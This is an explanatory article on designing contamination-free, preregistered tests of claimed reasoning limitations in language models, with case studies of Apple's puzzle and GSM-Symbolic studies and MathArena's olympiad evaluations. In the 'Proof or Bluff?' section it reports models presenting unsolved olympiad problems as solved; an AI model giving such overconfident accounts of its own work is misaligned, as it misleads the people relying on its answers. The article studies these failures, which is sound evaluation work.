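# Designing temporally clean tests of claimed reasoning limitations in language models

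## What a temporally clean test is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since such chatbots came into wide use, researchers have published limitation claims, which are statements that language models cannot do a particular thing, such as plan a series of actions, prove a new theorem, or forecast an election.

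Counting a model's right answers on a set of problems can be a poor test of a claimed reasoning limitation, mostly because of timing. The model may have seen the answers during training, and the tester may decide what counts as a pass only after looking at the results. A temporally clean test rules out both problems. It uses questions whose answers the model could not have seen, and the tester fixes the predictions and scoring rules before anyone knows the results.

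### Training, cutoffs and recall

Most of the work of building a model goes into pretraining, which Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares to autocomplete. The model reads a text word by word and assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and training adjusts it slightly to make the actual next word more probable in similar contexts. A model may process more than a trillion words this way. Later rounds of training teach it to follow instructions. Because the developer has to stop collecting text at some point, a model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data supposedly contains nothing. Developers report this date themselves, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call it "more of a guideline than a guarantee".

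Old exam papers and puzzle collections are on the web with their solutions, so many of them end up in the training text. When a model answers an old problem correctly, it may have worked the problem out or reproduced a solution from its training. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe two students who can't be told apart by their marks because both score 92% on an exam, although one reasoned through every question and the other had seen the answer key.

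Recall can account for nearly a whole score. In the experiments of *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four public models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, with their official solutions, though none of this was in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and in one case copied a spelling mistake from the original. Its HumanEval score was 100%; with every reproduced problem marked wrong, 3.66% remained. (The lower figure is not an estimate of the model's programming ability, since a model can memorise a problem and also be able to solve it. It is the part of the score that detected memorisation cannot explain.)

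Recall also has weaker forms. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen three school-style maths questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need several steps of reasoning to answer its next question, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern, even if nobody ever published that exact question.

Telling a model to disregard what it has stored doesn't help much either. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. The model was right 97.6% of the time for the years before 2010, 98.0% for the years after, and 40% for quarters beyond its real cutoff, October 2023. The 40% is a rough figure because only a handful of such quarters existed by then, but the nearly equal accuracy before and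 after 2010 would be hard to explain if the instruction had worked.

Leakage is any route by which information about the answers reaches the model before or during the test. Angulo and colleagues count five routes. The training text may contain the test item itself, the source from which somebody wrote the item, the later event that settled the question, or so many items of the same pattern that a new one poses no new difficulty. The fifth route is a model looking up the answer during the test, through web access or a stray file. Testers usually respond with post-cutoff problems, whose answers first became available after the training cutoff, or with held-out problems, which their owners keep from the public and from developers until the test. Neither closes every route. If a doctor writes a secret exam question from a published case report, for example, the training text may still contain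 the report.

### Three readings of "models cannot do X"

"Models cannot do X" can mean that this model failed under these conditions, that no current model succeeds, or that no model of this kind ever will. It is easy to test one of these claims and report another. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models of its day on planning problems and described the results as "confirming that LLMs can't plan even in a simple common sense domain", at least without outside help. That conclusion is undated and covers all LLMs, although the experiments covered only particular models. A year later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) took up the same questions for o1, a new OpenAI model designed to reason before answering. The retest was a good idea, and it makes sense only if the earlier finding was about the models of 2023.

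To show that a given model failed under given conditions, a researcher needs to record the exact model version, the wording of the questions, the tools, the computing budget, and every attempt with its outcome. Someone also needs to read the failures, because a single failed item may come from unstable output, an ambiguous question or a grading program that misread the answer. For this reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats such a failure as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

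Showing that no current model succeeds at a task requires testing all the leading models, with a serious effort to get the best performance from each. Bowman considers one model's consistent failure far from sufficient evidence that no other model can do the task. A claim about current models also needs a date, because any new release could overturn it. Bowman observes that a model often fails consistently at a task that a successor, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well.

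Failed tests, however many, cannot establish that no model of this kind will ever succeed. That takes an argument covering models nobody has built yet, which in practice means a proof, and proofs depend on assumptions. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers for each piece of a word they produce. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, if it has to answer at once, can solve only problems that can be solved by a circuit whose number of layers does not grow with the length of the input. Such a transformer cannot work out the net effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects. (At higher numerical precision, this result depends on a widely held conjecture.) The paper also proves that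 a transformer allowed to write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, can solve any problem solvable by a circuit with as many gates as there are steps.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, extended the negative half to every transformer, however it was trained. If the chain of thought is replaced with anything that does not depend on its content, the model can do no better than the best shallow circuit. In their experiments, small transformers solved shuffle-like problems of every length tested, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. The claim that no transformer can solve such problems without a chain of thought therefore has the right sort of evidence behind it. The broader claim that no transformer can solve them at all is false, since these transformers did so with a chain of thought.

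*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further, arguing from computability and information theory that five weaknesses, including "reasoning degradation", persist however large models grow. Anyone planning a test needs to know which task such an argument covers and under which assumptions. For example, a theorem that every program must fail on some input does not show whether a given logic puzzle is one of those inputs.

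### What a success proves and what a failure proves

One clean success refutes "cannot". Failures, however many, only bound how often the model succeeds under the conditions of the test.

A correct answer does not refute a claimed limitation if the answer was leaked or the model guessed it by luck, so a clean test has to guard against both. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent runs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes capabilities that are completely absent, partially present and robustly present. A clean success rules out only complete absence. It does not refute the claim that models cannot do X *reliably*, which has to be tested by measuring success rates.

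Failures are hard to interpret partly because of chance. A model that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts will still fail twenty times in a row about one time in eight. The larger difficulty is elicitation, everything a tester does to get a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques, including prompts that encourage splitting up a task, tools such as a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several answers, and a harness, which is software around the model that calls it many times and has it check and revise its work.

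A failure under weak elicitation may be poor evidence of what a model can't do. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the word-pieces that a model reads and writes, than testers normally allow. Raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to five million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which collects expert questions from many subjects. The extra tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench, a medical test. However, the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems, and in half the runs the models learned after each submission whether it was right. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was still about 8 points.

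AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a more extreme example, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at ten million would have seen only failures, and would have been wrong to conclude that no current model can succeed. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on the model's capability.

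### Four dates

Whether a test is temporally clean depends on the order of four dates: when the tester fixed the rules, when the answers became available, when the developer fixed the model, and when the test ran. The model's release date is safer to use than its stated training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues call the release date a strict upper bound on how recent the training data can be, provided the developer does not later add new facts to the system prompt.

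An invented example shows how the order of events matters. A researcher claims that language models cannot solve a kind of logic puzzle whose answers are too long to guess. A newspaper has twenty new puzzles of this kind, which it will print with their solutions on 8 June, and it gives her the puzzles in advance. She chooses a model released on 1 May. On 20 May she posts her rules, which say that the model gets one attempt at each of the twenty puzzles and that two correct solutions will refute the claim. She runs the test on 2 June, and the model solves three puzzles, which refutes the claim. Each of the other rows in the table changes one detail of this example.

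| Version | Model fixed | Rules fixed | Test run | Answers available | What three solved puzzles mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1 May | 20 May | 2 June | 8 June | The claim is wrong |
| Newer model | 1 September | 20 May | 2 September | 8 June | Perhaps reasoning, perhaps recall |
| Late rules | 1 May | 3 June | 2 June | 8 June | Whatever the researcher now decides |
| Late run | 1 May | 20 May | 10 June | 8 June | Nothing, if the model could search the web |

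If she writes the rules late, she has already seen the three solutions when she sets the pass mark. She may honestly feel that those three were the easy ones and that ten would be a fairer standard, but nobody, including her, can know whether she would have said so in May.

Even in the planned version, the model was available for nineteen days before she posted her rules, long enough to try it on fifty kinds of puzzle and pick the one where it did worst. She could rule this out by posting the rules before the model exists, but then the newspaper would have to hold back its solutions until she had tested the new model. A test is prospective if either the answers or the model being tested do not yet exist when the tester fixes the rules.

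What she posted on 20 May is a preregistration: a dated public record of the hypothesis, the method and the analysis, made before the results exist. Angulo and colleagues did the same for an audit of 41 documents that report or discuss test scores. Before anyone had classified a document, they registered the prediction that fewer than a quarter in each group would state the elicitation budget. The overall figure turned out to be 13%. (It is approximate, since the two people classifying the documents often disagreed about when an item applied.)

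### Leakage, moving goalposts and selective reporting

Leakage usually raises a model's score, but it can also lower it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker of Kimi K3.1 on a set of command-line tasks. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old rule, which was wrong for the edited task. A model can also score poorly despite leakage. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model told to ignore later events may imitate a worse forecaster, in which case we can't judge its skill from its errors.

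Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success or failure after the result is known. A sceptic does this by deciding that the puzzles a model solved never required real reasoning. An enthusiast can also do it, by accepting a proof with a gap because the idea was good, or by allowing a second hint after the first has failed.

Selective reporting means publishing some attempts, outcomes or models and leaving out others because of their results. A company can show only the one brilliant answer out of fifty, and a critic can try fifty puzzles and publish only the one embarrassing failure. Either report may be accurate, but readers also need the other forty-nine results. Preregistration helps by giving readers a list of what should be reported.

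### Scoring forecasts

Some limitation claims concern forecasting, where the model gives a probability instead of an answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always saying 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better to say 0.5 every time.

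One success cannot refute a claim about average performance, such as "Models cannot forecast as well as experts." Even a very poor forecaster can score 0.04 on a single question. To refute the claim, a model must achieve a lower average score than the experts on the same questions, over enough questions that luck is an unlikely explanation.

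## Puzzle tests: "The Illusion of Thinking" and GSM-Symbolic

Testers can use a computer to generate questions that a model has not seen, rather than wait for new ones. The computer can enlarge a puzzle or change the names and numbers in an old exam question. Generated problems cost almost nothing to produce, the tester controls how hard they are, and a program can check the answers. Researchers at Apple used such problems to support two of the best-known claims about the limitations of language models, one about school arithmetic (October 2024) and one about puzzles (June 2025). Critics responded to each within weeks. Most of the objections since then have concerned impossible puzzles, output limits, statistics and ambiguous questions rather than leakage.

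### Four puzzles of growing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles whose size the researchers could set. They chose puzzles because they distrusted exam problems. People did better on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, than on the 2024 one, but the models did worse, perhaps because the 2024 problems were in their training data.

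| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty cell, by slides and jumps, never moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
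| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river; no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there | Roughly proportional to n | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Merge two stacks of blocks into one, in a given order | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks, earlier for some models |

Each model had to list every move in its solution, which did not have to be the shortest. A simulator then carried out the moves in order, and the whole answer failed if any move was illegal. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

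On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of their token budget left. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference to the size at which accuracy collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and suggested that current approaches may be meeting fundamental barriers, although they had tested only a handful of models from early 2025.

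The puzzles give good control over difficulty, but they are not new. There is only one standard eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, so 25 attempts at it all use the same problem, and programs that solve it are widely available on the web. Familiarity with a puzzle does little to weaken a claim that a model fails at it, but it makes comparisons between puzzles harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a Tower of Hanoi but went wrong around the fourth move of River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce in the training text.

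### Impossible crossings and long answers

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The original study included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. (Lawsen credits the chatbot Claude Opus with most of the writing.) In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They add that the models had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen's objection is correct, but it does not explain that earlier collapse.

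Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, ten times each. It reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 actor-agent pairs when the boat held four people, and did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. In a four-person boat, one pair can stay aboard and fetch the others one pair at a time, so the 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but only requires repeating a simple routine. With five pairs and a three-person boat, very few sequences work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The replication used a different model from those in the original study, so it is unclear whether the original models would have done as well.

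Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 40,950 tokens and a 13-disk one takes 81,910, which exceeds the 64,000-token budget. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models failed at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues instead that models choose to stop early. One model did write that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early may account for some of the failures, but Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50.

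Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation more directly. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress.

A smaller complaint was about the wording of the Blocks World prompt. Lawsen quotes a prompt that told the models to find the *minimum* sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest sequence is much harder than finding any sequence that works. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

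### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models were right nearly every time and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues reject this kind of test. They argue that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who asks students to integrate by hand isn't interested in what software can do. They have a point about Hanoi, where a model may simply recall a correct program. But writing out 255 moves without a mistake tests careful execution, and it's odd to treat that as the only thing "reasoning" could mean. If a person wrote the program and then lost track at move 40, most teachers wouldn't conclude that they had failed to understand the puzzle.

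Whether a test allows tools can decide the result. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on circuit problems, frontier models got 1% of the deepest problems right without tools and at least 88% when they could write and run code.

### Slips or a breakdown of reasoning?

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its probability of producing a flawless list of L moves is p^L. For a list of 255 moves, that is p^255. The table gives this probability for two error rates.

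| Disks | Moves | Flawless list at 99% per move | Flawless list at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% |

All-or-nothing scoring turns a small, constant error rate into a steep drop in accuracy as puzzles get longer. A model that gets 99 moves in 100 right would fall from 73% of puzzles solved with five disks to 8% with eight, with no change in how it reasons.

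This is a problem for the most natural reading of newer results. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, ran nine puzzles, among them Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping, on models that included Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. Accuracy again fell abruptly past a certain size, often by more than 50%. They had proposed that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, and that pattern matching would collapse. Yet in describing the Tower of Hanoi they give the same formula, p^L, and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. An abrupt fall therefore can't tell the two apart. What the study does show is that the collapse did not end with the models of early 2025. (Both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro have since had successors.)

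*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides direct evidence for slips. Researchers asked for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not fit. Accuracy showed the same decline as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched a model in which small random errors add up.

Some of Apple's observations fit this account badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, and under a constant error rate the number of disks should not affect how far it gets. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable next token. It then collapsed at eight disks, which it had solved 18.2% of the time with ordinary random sampling. They take this as evidence against sampling as the explanation. The result rules out unlucky random draws as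 the main cause, but the most probable token can still be wrong.

The result in *The Illusion of Thinking* about supplying the algorithm is also weaker than it looks, at least for Checker Jumping. The prompt gave a backtracking search, which tries moves and undoes those that lead to a dead end. Following it by hand can take far more work than writing down the 24 moves of the answer. The experiments in *LEAD* (2026) are better designed. The prompt contained the optimal strategy, and the model had to write down each move and the resulting position, so the researchers could distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position.

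### GSM-Symbolic: old questions with new numbers

The earlier Apple study, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school-level word problems. The researchers suspected that many of these problems had appeared in models' training data. They turned 100 of the test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks, and attached conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled each template 50 times to produce 5,000 questions, or 50 versions of the same 100-question exam.

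They gave these to 25 models. New names alone changed the scores a little, and new numbers changed them more. The researchers also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, such as a further discount on a phone call. Finally, they added a clause that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

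| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. For the two strongest models in the table, most of the support for this hypothesis comes from the last column.

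### The statistical objections

A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 new ones, and found significant drops for most models. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, allowed for uncertainty in both the original and new scores. Of the 25 models, 21 showed no significant difference between the old and new questions, three did significantly worse on the new ones, and one did significantly better. Taken together, the models showed some weak evidence of a decline.

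(There is an oddity in Apple's table of results. For five models, the base version and the instruction-tuned version have identical scores on the new questions, down to the decimals, even where their scores on the old questions differ. Two of the four significant differences, those for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, involve such pairs. If one set of results stands in for both versions, those two comparisons may be between different models.)

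In a later revision, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should get it right whatever the people in it are called, so any variation is informative, and treating each answer as a weighted coin toss hides that variation. This is reasonable to test, and it requires comparing answers question by question instead of comparing totals. People don't quite meet this standard of consistency, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, though they expect human errors on such easy sums to be very rare.

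The new questions differed from the old ones in the size of their numbers as well as in wording. ICLR Blogposts noted that one original question involves 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers in the new questions are systematically larger. They reran 20 of the open models, using a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates, and found a significant change in eight. When they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight.

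This does not fully rule out the original suspicion. For two small models out of the 20, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. That is a much narrower finding than the one that became famous. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so we can learn little from the rerun about the strongest models of any year.

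### Was the irrelevant clause irrelevant?

The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that the drop in accuracy on questions with irrelevant clauses was statistically significant for every model. The remaining doubt is about the questions, which Apple never released.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the test with new clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in the style of Apple's three published examples, which gave 945 usable questions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy on these much as the 2024 models had. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On those 117, the three models lost between zero and two points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the models were mostly making a sensible guess that the added clause mattered, since people rarely mention a detail such as five kiwis being small unless it is relevant.

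The sorting of the clauses is the weakest part of this test. A language model filtered out clauses that might mislead a reasonable solver, and it may have removed the ones that mislead language models. For example, it rejected a clause mentioning that *last season* the same bags held 8 kg each, which most readers would easily ignore. A second model, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drop vanished on its selection too. The 2026 models therefore seem to cope with obviously irrelevant information. Finding out whether they do worse than people on the less obvious cases would require giving people the same questions.

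### What rules fixed in advance would have settled

New questions keep a model from reciting memorized answers, but "The Illusion of Thinking" reported failures, and recitation does not usually cause those. A test made up entirely of new questions can still be invalid, because a wrong answer may result from a flaw in the question or the scoring. Apple's researchers could have addressed much of this problem before running any models.

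Solvability is the easiest thing to check. A six-pair River Crossing puzzle has at most 8,192 positions, since each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either of two banks. An ordinary computer can search all of them almost instantly. If the researchers had required a solver to succeed on every puzzle before giving it to a model, no model would have faced an impossible one.

A budget rule is nearly as simple. For example, limiting a complete answer to half of the token limit caps the Tower of Hanoi at 11 disks. The tester also has to decide how to treat answers that break off or come in the wrong format. Shojaee and colleagues filtered out responses that did not follow the requested format. Under a rule like that, a model that declines to list 1,023 moves could either count as a failure or drop out of the data, so readers need to know the rule and how many answers it affected.

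Partial answers could have been the most useful evidence for settling the argument. A researcher can measure a model's error rate per move on puzzles with three to seven disks, use it to predict the scores at eight, nine and ten, and publish the prediction before testing those sizes. Scores close to the prediction would mean that slips explain the collapse, while scores far below it would mean that something else breaks down as the puzzle grows, which is roughly what Apple's researchers believe. With only the all-or-nothing curve, both sides could interpret the results as support for their own view.

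For GSM-Symbolic, the corresponding rules would have kept the new numbers in the same range as the old ones, compared each question with its own variants, and named the size of drop that mattered. Human readers who had not seen any model's answers could have checked the irrelevant clauses. (Contest problems usually come with this sort of checking already done, which is one reason to test models on them.)

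Neither study specified in advance which results would count against its claim. When models wrote correct programs for the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen counted this as success and Shojaee and colleagues did not. The original prompts asked for lists of moves, so Shojaee and colleagues had arguably already made that choice. But they explained why they excluded tools only in a reply to critics, after the programs had worked, so readers could not tell whether they would have accepted a correct program before seeing that models could write one.

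## New contest problems: the 2025 and 2026 mathematics olympiads

Mathematics contests publish new problems on known dates every year. The organisers check each problem and try to avoid any that are too similar to earlier ones, and the contestants' scores allow comparison with humans. A tester who gives the problems to a model within hours of the contest gets post-cutoff problems without having to write any. A group in Zurich and Sofia has tested models this way since early 2025. Its tests led to a widely noticed limitation claim in March 2025 and, a year later, provided some of the best evidence that the claim no longer held.

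### How MathArena works

For their project *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) copy out the problems of a recurring contest as soon as they appear and check the copies by hand. Each model attempts every problem four times with the settings its developer recommends, and its score is the average. When the answer is a number or formula, a program and a language model each compare it with the official answer, and a person reviews any disagreement. Human graders mark proofs.

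The tests take place a few hours to a few days after the contest. Retraining a model takes much longer, though a developer could in theory update one in that time. The public leaderboard marks models released after the contest. The 2025 paper covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven contests, for about $2,000 in model fees.

### Scores before and after a contest

Scores on a new contest can also help check for leakage in older ones. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better. Balunovic and colleagues measured the gap, using students' results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose that students at the 90th percentile scored 60% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. A model that scores 70% on the 2025 problems should then score about 60% on the 2024 ones, and a much higher 2024 score suggests leakage.

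Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicts, and the Qwen team's QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training sets. The method assumes that the same problems are hard for models and students, which won't always be true. But a general difference between models and students would probably have shown up on both contests.

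Programming contests had already given similar evidence. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from three contest websites and labelled each with its publication date, so that testers could score a model month by month. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model scored about 60% on problems that the site LeetCode published in May 2023, and about zero on those from September, the month DeepSeek's models came out. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems newer than its training cutoff. Codestral scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. Scores on AtCoder, another of the sites, stayed fairly level, and several models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, showed no sharp drop on any site. Testers therefore have to check for leakage separately for each model and each source of problems.

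The testing company Vals AI no longer runs new models on LiveCodeBench because scores have levelled off near the top. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the archived leaderboard, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench*, with 90.52% as of September 2026. The benchmark's newest problems date from 2025, so this year's models may have been trained on all of them. To compare results on problems published before and after training, Vals AI now uses programming olympiads from three years. Many models do worst on the 2026 problems, which appeared after the models were trained, but Gemini 4 Argon solved every one.

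### "Proof or Bluff?"

Each answer on the AIME is just a whole number between 0 and 999. Students who do well enough go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems over two days and requires a full proof for each. By early 2025 the best models matched top students on the AIME. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models could also write proofs. The 2025 USAMO took place on 19 and 20 March, and Petrov and colleagues gave the problems to leading reasoning models within hours. They posted the first version of their paper on 27 March.

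Four judges marked the proofs. Each had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the final stage of selection for one, and they practised on three problems from 2024. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the judges wrote one from solutions that they had found on an online forum and verified. Each proof was worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42 over the six problems. Problem 1, for example, is to prove that when n is odd and large enough, every digit of nᵏ written in base 2n exceeds a given number d. The judges gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound, and one for choosing a large enough n. Two judges marked each proof independently, and in the first round they did not know which model had written it.

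The first six models averaged between 0.9 points (OpenAI's o3-mini) and 2.0 points (DeepSeek-R1), so all scored below 5%. Each model wrote 24 proofs, and none of the 144 earned full marks.

The judges also recorded the first serious error in each proof and sorted the errors into four types:

- **Logic.** This was the most common type, and covers steps that do not follow or that the model never justified. o3-mini often dismissed a crucial step as "trivial".
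- **Assumption.** The proof relies on something unproven or false. In the geometry problem, o3-mini took for granted that a certain point lay outside a circle.
- **Creativity.** The whole approach is wrong. Problem 3 describes a game that Alice can always win, but most models argued that Bob wins. A model often repeated the same wrong approach in all four attempts.
- **Algebra and arithmetic.** The models were generally good at calculation, though DeepSeek-R1 made noticeably more slips than the others.

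Some mistakes looked like side effects of training on problems with a single final answer. QwQ-32B correctly worked out that the condition in Problem 5 holds for all even numbers, then gave 2 as its final answer. The models' outputs nearly always presented the problem as solved, whereas students usually know when they have failed to solve one.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and that closing the gap would take substantial advances. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus presented the scores as an example of what happens when testers minimise the chance of leakage.

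### From under 5% to full marks

| Contest | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, best of the first six | 5% |
| USAMO, March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% |
| IMO, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of 32 proofs | 32% |
| IMO, July 2025 | Unreleased models from Google and OpenAI | 83% |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% |
| IMO, July 2026 | Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 100% |

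Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to do much better, with 10.3 points on the 2025 USAMO. Petrov and colleagues count it among the models available before the problems became public, but its version name contains the date 25 March, five days after the contest, and the best model released before the contest scored just below 5%, according to a later MathArena paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Leakage is unlikely either way, since five days is too short to retrain a model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and a new version of DeepSeek-R1, all released in April or May, scored between 19% and 30%. The solutions had been online for weeks by then, but these models earned nearly all their points on the two easiest problems, which would be unexpected if they had memorised the solutions.

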